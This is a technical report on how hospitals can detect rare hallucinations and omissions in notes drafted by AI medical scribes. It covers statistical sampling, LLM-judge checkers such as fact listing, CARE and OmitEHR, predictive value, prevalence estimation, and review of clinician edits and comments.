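Suppose only one doctor in 50 phrases results in a way that the scribe mishandles. A group of 31 doctors has a 47% chance of including at least one such doctor, and reading more of their notes cannot raise the chance of detection above that. Reviewing 30 notes from each of 500 doctors would take about the same amount of work and would almost certainly include several such doctors.

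Besides a doctor, several notes can share a consultation, as with the retracted thumb splint, or a patient, as with the Geneva discharge summaries. Notes from the same version of the software are also related, and an update to the language model can make thousands of older notes a poor guide to the new version.

### Targeted sampling

A rare failure takes much less reading to find when reviewers know where it occurs, as with the examinations invented in telephone notes. Suppose the scribe drops "null" only when the input is among the longest 2%, and then in 1 of 100 notes. The overall rate is still 1 in 5,000 (0.02 × 0.01), but reviewers who read only the notes from those long inputs need 299 of them for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. A random review needs 50 times as many for the same chance.

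The Davis pilot would have had about 151 notes from the longest 2% of inputs. Reading only those would give a 78% chance of seeing the failure, the same as reading all 7,545, because the other 7,394 could not contain it. Targeting does not shorten the wait for notes, however, because a clinic has to produce about 15,000 to collect 299 from that group.

Targeting one group of notes helps only if someone guesses the right group. If the error is unrelated to length, 299 long notes are no better than 299 random ones and have a 6% chance of including a case. If it occurs only with short inputs, the long notes have no chance of including one. A review that finds nothing in the long notes bounds the failure rate at 1% for long inputs but does not bound the rate elsewhere. As *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes, the rule of three also applies to subgroups,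 but each subgroup needs its own *n*.

A sample can also leave out a group by accident. Family practice and internal medicine supplied 83% of the notes that the Davis physicians rated. Obstetrics and gynaecology supplied four, and the pilot's only endocrinologist rated none. If the scribe regularly garbled insulin doses that only an endocrinologist would dictate, the raters would have missed it. Even for obstetrics and gynaecology, finding no instance of a particular failure in four notes is compatible with that failure occurring in up to 53% of notes.

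Sampling from too wide a group is a smaller mistake than sampling from the wrong one. Reviewers who suspect length but are unsure of the threshold could sample from the longest 10% of inputs. The failure would then affect 1 in 500 notes in the group, and they would need to read 1,497 notes, a tenth of what a random review requires. For about the same effort, they could read 299 notes from each of five suspect groups, such as telephone consultations, visits with an interpreter and recordings with heavy background noise.

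It makes sense to add some notes picked at random, because nobody can list every condition in advance.

### Average scores

Even when reviewers spot an error in a note, averaging the scores can hide it. Many comparisons of AI scribes report little except averages. One of the larger ones comes from the Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to US military veterans. Ashok Reddy and colleagues published it in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026.

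Eleven AI scribes and a group of human clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated primary care visits. Raters who did not know who or what had written each note scored it on ten qualities, including accuracy, organisation and freedom from hallucination. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the human notes scored higher in all five cases. The gap was widest for a back pain visit with background noise, where the clinicians averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the scribes 20.3, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). For chest pain, the clinicians averaged 42.2 and the scribes 34.8, and for heart failure the averages were 38.4 and 32.8. Across all five visits, the scribes fell furthest behind on thoroughness, by 1.23 points out of 5 (HealthDay, 2026).

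Averages reveal common weaknesses like these, but a single dangerous sentence has little effect on them. If a note invents a drug allergy but is otherwise perfect, a rater who notices might give it 1 out of 5 for freedom from hallucination and 5 for each of the other nine qualities. The total would be 46, higher than the clinicians' average in any of the three visits above. If only one of the six raters who scored each note noticed the allergy, the note would average 49.3.

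Averaging across products also hides differences between them. The scribes' average score of 20.3 for back pain could mean that all eleven products wrote poor notes, or that four wrote decent notes, scoring about 38, and seven scored the minimum of 10. Federal Practitioner reports that the researchers' contracts prevented them from interpreting the results for specific vendors, so they could not say which products did badly. Even a good result would not have been reassuring about rare failures, because each product wrote only five notes, one per visit. Even if those visits had been a random sample, five notes without a serious failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

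Two studies had enough test cases to compare average performance with the worst results. Both tested medical tasks other than note-writing, so their error rates do not apply to documentation tools.

*A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models on 690 invented medical scenarios. Red teaming means deliberately trying to provoke failures, and many scenarios had misleading wording, missing context or conflicting details. Each response received a score between 0 and 1. Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic, had one of the three highest averages, 0.973, but scored 0 on at least one scenario. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model from OpenAI, averaged 0.887 but never scored below 0.53. A single complete failure among 690 scenarios lowers the average by at most about 0.0014, too little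 to notice.

The lowest score also has weaknesses. It can rest on a single response, and a model tested on more scenarios has more chances to produce a bad one. The scoring may also have missed some failures. GPT-5 graded the responses first, and people then checked about 10% of them, chosen mostly because they looked risky or because the automated grading was in dispute. The reviewers found that GPT-5 had scored responses too highly when a sympathetic tone masked a missing safety step. Feier and colleagues acknowledge that rare failures may remain in the other 90%. As with other targeted sampling, a person was less likely to see an error that the automated grader had missed. Feier and colleagues all work for John Snow Labs, which sells AI software for health care.

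Serious errors can also be concentrated in a few inputs. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on RadSaFE-200, a set of 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked in advance which wrong answers could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement if someone acted on them. Without reference material, the models chose one of these high-risk answers 12.0% of the time on average. For the 15 worst questions, the rate ranged from 52.9% to 97.1%. Those questions, 7.5% of the test, accounted for nearly half of the high-risk errors. All 34 models got the worst question wrong, and 33 of them chose a high-risk answer.

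Higher average accuracy did not always make the models safer. When they received passages from an online radiology reference, they answered 76.0% of the questions correctly and made high-risk errors on 9.6%. When a more elaborate search process supplied a report instead, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but high-risk errors also rose, to 10.3%.

The clustering also limits what can be learned from a large number of answers. The 34 models gave 6,800 answers in each set-up, but to only 200 questions, and models often failed on the same ones. Adding a thirty-fifth model would reveal little about which other questions are dangerous. The choice of questions matters more than the number of models, particularly in a small test. A random sample of five of the 200 questions, matching the number of visits in the comparison of scribes, would include none of the 15 worst about two times in three.

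## Screening notes with automated checkers

A clinic that can't spend a year checking 15,000 notes can have a second language model read them first and pass only the suspicious ones to a clinician. Developers call this checker an LLM judge. It receives the source, the draft note and an instruction, such as to check whether the transcript supports every statement in the note. It returns a verdict, a score or a list of errors.

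Judges find hallucinations more easily than omissions. If a note lists ramipril, a blood-pressure drug, the judge can search the transcript for it and flag the sentence if nobody mentioned the drug. If a note leaves out an allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic, every sentence in the note may still be correct. The judge has to find the allergy in the transcript, decide that it belongs in the note and confirm that the note never mentions it. A prompt to check for missing important information doesn't specify which facts to look for.

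*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) relates this to a general weakness of language models. It cites AbsenceBench, a 2025 test that gave models an original document and an edited copy. The models found insertions reliably, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% on deletions. The proposed cause is that a deleted sentence leaves no tokens for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates tokens to one another, to act on. Models recovered much of the loss when the AbsenceBench researchers put a placeholder wherever text was missing. Adding placeholders to a clinical note would require already knowing what the note lacks.

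A judge that checks the note against only the transcript also cannot detect a speech-recognition error, such as a deleted "null", because the note still matches the transcript.

### A benchmark with planted errors

Fox and colleagues, who ran the three-scribe census, needed to know exactly what was missing from each note. Public collections pair consultations with clinicians' notes, but all 98 notes the team audited differed from the transcript in at least one material way. The team therefore had a language model list the facts in each transcript, audited the lists with further model calls, and corrected the clinicians' notes to match.

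They then planted a single error in a copy of a repaired note. This gave them 500 pairs, 298 in which the copy lacked a fact and 202 in which it had a fact added or altered. Removing a fact completely was difficult because clinical notes repeat information. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed verification.

Eight versions of a judge scored the notes in 495 of these pairs. The versions differed in whether the instruction mentioned missing information, whether the judge gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it answered once or eight times. Paired discrimination is the share of pairs in which the judge scored the flawed note below the clean one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. It ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 across the eight versions for added or altered content, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

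In a clinic, the judge has no clean copy to compare the note with. The version with the best paired score on omissions flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Two of the yes-or-no versions flagged 40% to 42% of the flawed notes, but also about 32% of the clean ones.

Rewording the judge's prompt helped little. The team's company, Composo, uses a judge whose prompt includes the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting the line did not improve detection. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised detection to 25.6%, but the judge also flagged 12.1% of clean notes. Prompts found by automatic search improved results on the consultations used to select them, but not on new ones.

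The choice of model made a larger difference. The main results come from a GPT model with its reasoning switched off, as a company might run it to save time and money. A Gemini model with one of the same prompts flagged 19% to 21% of notes with omissions and 1% to 4% of clean notes. The Gemini model's reasoning could not be switched off and may account for some of the improvement. Gemini still detected added or altered content much better than omissions.

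Unlike automated checkers, human reviewers may catch omissions about as often as factual errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the factual errors.

### Listing the facts before checking the note

The remedy that worked best was to replace the open question about missing information with a series of specific ones. For a consultation in which the patient mentions a clindamycin allergy, it would work as follows:

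1. A model reads the transcript without seeing the note and lists the clinically relevant facts, including the allergy. The lists averaged about 39 facts.
2. A second model call removes duplicates and facts that the transcript does not support, then grades the rest by severity. It grades the allergy as critical.
3. The judge takes each fact in turn and decides whether the note contains it fully, partly or not at all. Another check looks again at the facts marked absent.
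4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent and tells the reviewer which one.

The last step avoids the problem with averages. Clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and flawed notes contained 92.9%. The averages were close because one missing fact out of 38 barely changes the percentage. On a subset of the benchmark, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of the flawed notes at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

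On the full evaluation set, the fact-listing method caught 72 of 293 notes with an omission (24.6%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 112 clean notes (2.7%). It did better on critical omissions, catching 39.7%.

The automatic prompt search produced a second method, a prompt that told the model to list the transcript's facts and check them one by one within a single answer. It became useful only when Fox and colleagues let the model reason at length before answering. They ran the prompt three times per note and flagged the note if at least two runs scored it below 10 out of 10. This caught 36.9% of the flawed notes and 58.9% of those with a critical omission, and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the clean ones.

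| Checker | Paired discrimination on omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge, scored, eight answers | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Ordinary judge, yes or no, eight answers | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Fact listing, flag if a critical fact is absent | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt costs 4.6 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the checker that lists facts. However, the single prompt returns only a score, so the reviewer has to reread the whole note against the transcript, whereas the other checker directs the reviewer to the fact in question, such as an allergy.

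Step-by-step reasoning can also make a model worse at clinical tasks. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, asked 95 models to reason step by step through 87 tasks, and 82 of the models did worse on average than when they answered directly. Weaker models' performance dropped the most. A clinic that runs the single prompt on a different model therefore needs to test it again.

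Most of the improvement from fact listing comes from the separate verdicts. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the finished list but asked for one overall score, its paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. With separate verdicts on a similar list, it reached 0.79.

The method is weaker at detecting hallucinations, because an invented statement doesn't remove any of the listed facts. The method therefore needs an ordinary judge alongside it. The single prompt handles both kinds of error.

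The benchmark may favour fact listing, since the team built it by listing facts in a similar way. A physician compared the method with the best ordinary judge on ten notes where they disagreed, without knowing which had given which verdict, and agreed with fact listing every time. But the physician was an author of the study, and Composo sells evaluation tools. The same physician also regraded ten of the facts that had triggered flags, and considered only one critical at first but six after a second look with more context.

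### Repeated facts and real notes

Both methods fail when a fact is left out of its proper place in the note but appears elsewhere. For example, the clindamycin allergy might be missing from the history but appear in the plan as the reason for choosing another antibiotic. Fact listing caught none of the 57 omissions of this kind. The single prompt caught four, or 7%, which is about how often it flags a clean note.

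It is debatable whether these notes are flawed, since they still contain the information. But in 55 of the 61 such pairs in the whole benchmark, the remaining mention was under a different heading, where a doctor looking up allergies could miss it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but have not tested this.

The error rates also changed when the team tested the methods on 261 notes from commercial scribes. Fact listing flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of the notes in which the census had verified no errors. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real omissions, because the census used a strict review that probably cleared some flawed notes. With its threshold reset for these notes, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with a verified omission, at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. A clinic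 using either method would have to measure the rates on its own notes.

### CARE and OmitEHR

Two systems from overlapping teams at Stanford University flag individual sentences, which helps with long hospital records. Both look for important source sentences that the summary omits, but they judge importance differently.

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to score every source sentence for importance and for whether the summary covers it, and every summary sentence for support in the source. It then sets the thresholds for flagging on calibration documents in which a stronger model has already labelled the errors.

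For hallucinations, suppose there are *n* calibration documents, and *k* of them still contain at least one unflagged hallucination at a given threshold. CARE picks the threshold with the fewest flags for which

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the risk the hospital will accept. With 350 documents and α = 0.15, *k* can be at most 51. If future documents resemble the calibration set, the probability that a new one contains an unflagged hallucination is then at most 15%. For omissions, CARE limits the average share that it fails to show the reviewer, again to 15%, with 95% confidence in the calibration.

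These guarantees offer little protection against rare failures. If a hallucination occurs in 1 of 1,000 documents, CARE could miss every instance and stay far below 15%. The omission guarantee has the same weakness, because a document without omissions counts as having no misses. Both guarantees apply to averages over all documents, so they would also allow frequent misses in a small group such as telephone consultations. They also depend on the labelling model's definition of an error. On one set of doctor–patient conversations, CARE missed 6.7% of omissions by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by another's.

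Long records create more work for the reviewer. CARE showed reviewers 29% of the sentences in the conversations, but 66% (about 236 of 359) of those in the records used to write a set of discharge summaries. Scoring one of these records cost an estimated $0.87.

Three clinicians did 75 reviews, about half of them with CARE's flags, and a review took about 11 minutes either way. The clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions without flags, while CARE and the clinicians together found 79.0% with them. The 79.0% includes every omission CARE pointed out, whether or not the clinician acted on it. With flags, the clinicians themselves highlighted 60.3%, an increase that could be due to chance. An automated check found that omissions fell by similar amounts after editing with or without flags, so the study doesn't show that the flags improved the final summaries.

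Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) built *OmitEHR* to find important information missing from a draft summary without having a language model judge the importance of every sentence. They collected 5,000 past hospital admissions with their clinician-written summaries, and had a language model label which source sentences each summary reflected. They then trained a much smaller model to predict these labels. For a new admission, the smaller model picks the 100 sentences a clinician would be most likely to include, and a language model checks whether the draft summary covers them. OmitEHR flags the sentences that aren't covered.

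| | CARE | OmitEHR |
|---|---|---|
| Needed in advance | At least 19 labelled documents, preferably many more | Thousands of records with clinician-written summaries |
| Errors it looks for | Hallucinations and omissions | Omissions only |
| How it judges importance | A language model scores every source sentence | A small model predicts what clinicians would include |
| Guarantee | Limits on average risk | None |
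| Language-model cost on long records | Grows with the record; $0.87 for records averaging 359 sentences | Capped at 100 checks; $0.03 to $0.13 for records averaging about 580 sentences |

Two clinicians reviewed OmitEHR's ten highest-ranked flags for each of 25 admissions. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of the 250 flags as meaningful omissions, and both confirmed 71. When a language model judged importance instead, at least one clinician confirmed 83 flags and both confirmed 17. The flags included no sentences known to be unimportant, so the study did not measure how readily the clinicians would have confirmed those too.

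Lin and colleagues did not measure how many omissions OmitEHR misses, but it must miss some because it is capped at 100 sentences. On average, the top 100 contained only about half of the sentences that the clinician's summary reflected. The model also learns from clinicians' past habits, so if they rarely mentioned a kind of fact in their summaries, it will tend to rank that fact low, even when leaving it out could harm the patient.

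### Models that flag almost everything

All of these checkers depend on a model that can tell a correct note from a flawed one, and common accuracy scores can fail to show when a model can't. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) tested 15 models on pairs of notes that differed by one sentence, wrong in one note and correct in the other. Each model saw one note at a time, without a source, and decided whether it contained a medical error. It passed a pair only if it flagged the wrong note and cleared the correct one. Random guessing would pass 25% of pairs, and 13 of the 15 models averaged less than that.

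Many of these models still had moderate F1 scores. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are right:

F1 = 2 × (share of flags that are right × sensitivity) / (share of flags that are right + sensitivity).

If half the notes are flawed, a model that flags every note has a sensitivity of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 0.67, even though it cannot distinguish any flawed note from its correct version. Gemma 3-4B, a small open model from Google, came close to this, flagging 94% of the flawed notes and 93% of the correct ones. It passed 4.6% of pairs.

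The models often found the relevant sentence but misjudged it. On one of the four test sets, when a model flagged both the flawed note and its corrected version, it had usually cited the sentence containing the error as evidence in the flawed note.

These were open models with up to 70 billion parameters, which a hospital might run on its own computers to keep patient data private. GPT-5 mini, a proprietary model from 2025, was tested on only one set and passed 42.3% of its pairs, compared with 24.3% for the best open model. All the errors were substitutions, so the results do not apply directly to omissions. Still, a hospital choosing a checker should test it on pairs and ask for its false-alarm rate as well as its F1.

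### The share of flags that are right

When a failure is rare, most flags are false alarms even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 10 of a hospital's 10,000 notes have a serious omission, and fact listing performs as it did on the benchmark. It catches 24.6% of the 10, or about 2.5. It also flags 2.7% of the other 9,990, or about 270. The hospital gets about 272 flags, and fewer than 1% of them are correct.

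If *p* is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

*s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)).

*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the same formula for medical tests, where the result is called the positive predictive value. For the single prompt, the formula gives 0.6%, or about 3.7 real cases among 623 flags. If serious omissions are as easy to catch as the critical ones in the benchmark, fact listing finds four of the 10 rather than 2.5, but the number of false alarms stays the same. That number is uncertain because Fox and colleagues had only 112 clean notes. The 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0.9% to 7.6%, or from about 90 to 760 false alarms.

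The flags help reviewers choose which notes to read. The 272 flagged notes contain about 2.5 serious omissions, nine times as many as a random selection of the same size would contain on average (0.27). Finding 2.5 omissions at random would mean reading about 2,460 notes. At ten minutes a note, that would take 410 hours, compared with 45 for the flagged notes. A reviewer who only has to check one named fact may need less than ten minutes a note.

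The absence of a flag lowers the chance of a serious omission only slightly, from 0.1% to 0.08%. The 9,728 unflagged notes still contain about 7.5 of the 10 serious omissions. A clinician who reads unflagged notes less carefully could miss more errors than they would without the checker.

### Estimating the failure rate from the flags

It is tempting to use the number of flags to estimate how common the failure is. The share of all notes that the checker flags, *q*, includes both real cases and false alarms:

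*q* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*).

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to correct disease surveys for errors in the test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it the same way, using specificity (1 − *f*). In the example, *q* is 2.722%, so the formula gives (2.722 − 2.7) / (24.6 − 2.7) = 0.1%, the true rate.

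This works only because the example assumes the hospital knows the false-alarm rate exactly. If the hospital thinks the rate is 2.6% rather than 2.7%, the estimate becomes 0.122 / 22.0, or 0.55%. If it thinks the rate is 2.8%, the estimate is −0.36%, which is impossible. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the false-alarm rate shifts the estimate by about 0.46 points, more than four times the true rate.

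Disease surveys have the same problem. In *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, a letter about COVID-19 surveys, Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) warn that the estimator often gives negative values and ignores uncertainty in the test's estimated accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a confidence interval for LLM judges and a way to choose the human-labelled notes to narrow the interval.

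For a rare failure, however, no practical number of labelled notes is enough. Reviewers would need to check about 100,000 sound notes to measure a false-alarm rate of 2.7% to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence. At a base rate of 0.1%, they would find about 100 serious omissions in the process and could simply count them. The number of flags also varies by chance, typically by about 16 in 10,000 notes, which moves the estimate by about 0.7 percentage points even when the hospital knows both error rates exactly.

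The correction is even less stable for a weak checker. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the uncertainty can grow sharply when the denominator, *s* − *f*, is small. The yes-or-no judge that flagged 42.3% of flawed notes and 32.1% of clean ones has a denominator of 10.2 percentage points, so an error of 0.1 points in its false-alarm rate shifts the estimate by about one percentage point.

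Few or no flags can be just as misleading. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that check automated transactions, includes a case in which the judge flagged nothing. A correction based on flags cannot work in that case, and the lack of flags is not evidence that the failures are rare.

### Comparing groups of notes

Flags are more informative for comparing two groups of notes, because a false-alarm rate that is the same in both cancels out. If *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the shares flagged in each group, the difference between the failure rates is

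*p*₁ − *p*₂ = (*q*₁ − *q*₂) / (*s* − *f*).

Suppose a hospital runs fact listing on 5,000 notes from telephone consultations and 5,000 from in-person visits. Serious omissions affect 5% of the telephone notes and 0.1% of the in-person notes. The checker flags about 190 telephone notes and 136 in-person notes, a gap too large to be due to chance. The formula gives the correct difference of 4.9 points, and misjudging the false-alarm rate by 0.1 points changes that result by only about 0.02 points. Smaller differences are harder to detect. If omissions affected 2% of the telephone notes, the checker would flag about 157 of them, and a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

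The comparison fails if the checker makes more mistakes in one group. A false-alarm rate of 3.8% on telephone notes would also produce 190 flags, even if those notes had no more omissions than the other group. Such differences in error rates are plausible. In Zhang and Beheshti's experiments, the open model Qwen 3-8B flagged 36% of the Chinese notes and 69% of the Japanese ones, although 50% and 64% actually contained errors. Bedi and colleagues found that CARE's thresholds became less reliable when applied without recalibration to documents of a different length. The same problem arises when a hospital combines flags from several documentation tasks.

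Clinicians can remove the false alarms from the comparison by reading the flagged notes. In the telephone example, they would read 326 notes and confirm about 61 omissions in the telephone group and one in the other, a much clearer contrast than 190 flags against 136. A difference in false-alarm rates between the groups would then not affect the result, provided the clinicians applied the same standard to both. The checker would still need to be equally sensitive in both groups, which the hospital could test by removing the same kinds of facts from sound notes in each group and comparing how many of the omissions the checker catches.

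## Collecting errors noticed by clinicians and patients

Automated checkers miss many omissions, but a person is also supposed to read every draft. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to hospital trusts and regional health bodies, makes users responsible for reviewing, validating and approving a scribe's output before they rely on it for a patient's care. If clinicians always did this well, a hospital could find its scribe's errors by recording their corrections.

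### How many errors survive review

In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested this kind of review using drafts with known errors, an experiment summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions, and the researchers checked whether the physicians fixed them before "sending" the reply. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the flawed drafts. For each flawed draft, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the problem, and only one physician corrected all four. Ninety percent of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy.

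Fox and colleagues cite a study of drafted replies, probably this one, in which physicians caught omissions and factual errors about equally often. That comparison is based on only four flawed drafts, so it depends heavily on which errors they happened to contain. O'Kane and colleagues conclude from simulated consultations that omissions may be harder to spot.

The result may not carry over to visit notes. A clinician who signs a visit note was in the room and can compare the draft with their memory of the visit, which the physicians in a simulation could not do. But more than a fifth of the drafts in the experiment were flawed, and a reviewer who sees one dangerous error in 5,000 notes may be less alert.

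Review can also work much better. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But those errors may be easier to spot, because misheard words often produce nonsense, while a language model's mistakes tend to read like ordinary clinical sentences.

Careful review takes time. In simulations cited by O'Kane and colleagues, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft, or 90 minutes for 20 patients. In *Beyond human ears*, Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025) cite two studies of AI scribes, one that found a median saving of 2.6 minutes per appointment and another that found a saving of 34 seconds per note. Topaz and colleagues warn that employers may book more patients because of the promised savings, which would leave less time for review. A Kaiser Permanente psychotherapist quoted by HealthDay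 (2026) has the same worry.

Research on replies to patients also suggests that editing can cancel out the time AI saves. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that physicians may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own, based on an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots needed to edit nearly all the drafts they sent. If clinicians edit almost every draft and still miss most of the errors, an edited draft has not necessarily been checked for errors, since a clinician can improve the wording and leave a wrong dose in place.

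### Whether clinicians and models make the same mistakes

A second reader helps most when they notice what the first one misses. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals measure this before they adopt a language model. Clinicians first judge a set of cases without help. The model then judges the same cases from the same information, and evaluators mark both against a reference answer. Their invented example has 1,000 cases:

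| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71% of cases, or about seven cases. Both are wrong in 15, about twice as many, so some cases are probably difficult for both.

Amoei and colleagues developed the audit for diagnosis, but a clinic could adapt it to notes. Clinicians would list the important facts from a sample of visits before seeing the drafts, and a reviewer would compare the lists and drafts with the recordings. If the clinician and the scribe both left out an allergy, the clinician would probably not add it at sign-off. The Davis pilot's definition of an omission would have excluded this case.

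The order matters because a draft can influence the person who checks it. In a 2026 trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, diagnostic accuracy fell by 14 to 18 percentage points among physicians who received incorrect recommendations from a language model, despite 20 hours of training in using AI. A clinician's answer can also influence a model. In another trial, a model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. Clinicians who use a scribe normally see the draft before writing anything, which is the riskier order for their own judgement.

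Nobody knows how much clinicians' and models' errors overlap in practice. In a comparison on 2,133 written cases, models' errors were more like each other's than like physicians', which favours a human check over a second model. In breast screening, however, lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI. According to Amoei and colleagues, no hospital has yet published how often, on its own cases, unaided clinicians and a fixed language model both erred, only the clinicians erred, only the model erred, or neither erred.

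The audit also needs a very large sample. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. At the error rates in their example, a model whose errors were independent of the clinicians' would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. A failure that occurs in 1 of 5,000 notes would appear about four times in 20,000 notes, too few to estimate how often clinicians miss it.

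### Edits to drafts

A hospital can save each draft and compare it with the signed note. This takes none of the clinician's time and covers every note. Researchers often reduce the comparison to a single number, such as the share of words changed, but that number is a poor measure of how dangerous the draft's errors were. Restoring the word "null" to a 300-word note changes about 0.3% of the words, while turning bullet points into sentences may change half of them.

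The individual changes are more informative. If a clinician deletes the advice to continue Prozac, software can search the transcript for the drug. If nobody mentioned it, the draft probably contained a hallucination. If somebody did, the clinician may have cut the sentence for brevity or corrected a distortion.

Text that clinicians add is harder to interpret. A clinician who adds a clindamycin allergy may be correcting an omission, but clinicians also add findings they never said aloud and thoughts they had after the visit. The transcript can help here too, because if the patient mentioned the allergy, the draft should have included it. Edits still reveal hallucinations better than omissions, because a clinician can see an invented sentence in the draft but must remember what is missing.

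A draft signed without changes may be correct, or nobody may have read it, and the edit log is the same in both cases. If the 143 unedited notes in the Davis pilot were typical drafts that nobody had read, about eight would contain an error of grade 4 or 5. If the physicians had read all 143 carefully and found nothing to correct, there might be none. The time between opening and signing a draft can help identify unread notes, since four seconds is too short to read two pages. A long delay is weaker evidence that the note was read, because the clinician may have been on the phone.

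The log misses some edits. In a comparison that O'Kane and colleagues cite, most of the scribes required the clinician to copy and paste the draft into the patient's record. If the clinician corrects the note after pasting it, the scribe's vendor sees only the unedited draft. To capture those corrections, the hospital needs the signed version from the record.

### Ratings and comments

Clinicians can give a star rating in a second, but a low rating could mean an invented diagnosis or a layout the clinician dislikes. Comments are more specific. HealthDay reports that Abridge, a large scribe vendor, told KFF Health News it monitors star ratings, comments and edits.

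*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed comments that physicians in a large US hospital system had submitted through Abridge's app. Of 50,123 visits between June 2024 and October 2025, 467 (0.93%) had a written comment. The comments came from 55 of the 470 physicians, and one physician wrote 151 of them.

The team used software to group similar comments, removed 77 that did not concern safety, and grouped the remaining 390 again. Medication errors were the largest group, with 72 comments (18.5%), including wrong doses and unclear instructions for tapering a drug. The second-largest group, with 67, concerned sleep medicine. It seems to reflect a single specialist who commented often, so the scribe may be no worse at sleep medicine than at other subjects, although the group persisted when the team kept no more than ten comments from each physician.

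Automatic grouping favours common complaints. On the first pass, the software labelled 148 of the 467 comments as noise, although some clearly described safety problems. A lone comment about a dropped "null" could easily be labelled as noise too, because it resembles no other comment. Someone should therefore read every comment that mentions a drug, diagnosis, allergy or test result.

The other 415 physicians' notes may also have contained errors, since physicians may correct an error without reporting it, as Dai and colleagues point out. Suppose the scribe dropped "null" in 1 of 5,000 notes, or about ten in this collection. If physicians noticed a third of these errors, as in the experiment by Biro and colleagues, and only the 12% who ever commented reported what they noticed, the hospital could expect 0.4 reports in 16 months and would have about a one-in-three chance of receiving any.

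Comments are more useful when someone investigates them. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) linked 107 comments about Hyperscribe, a documentation tool, to internal investigations. Some investigations led to repairs, such as changing the prompt so that the tool could distinguish past from current medication orders. Others led to "customer education" because the tool had worked as designed and the clinician had expected something else. The paper also lists an unexplained problem in which one patient's data contaminated another's, which deserves attention even if only one person reports it.

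### Incident reports and patient corrections

Hospital staff file incident reports when something has gone wrong or nearly has. Unlike edit logs, these reports can describe an error's consequences, but staff often file them after the patient has been harmed. Topaz and colleagues describe two cases from older speech-recognition software. In one, "normal vascular flow" became "no vascular flow" and the patient had an unnecessary procedure. In the other, the record gave the wrong location for a tumour and surgeons operated on the wrong site.

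Incident reports are more likely to capture errors with obvious, immediate consequences. A missing family history of breast cancer might cause harm ten years later, when nobody connects it with an AI scribe. Staff may also report a wrong drug without knowing that software drafted the note. The record should therefore mark AI-drafted notes, and the reporting form should include a field for AI use.

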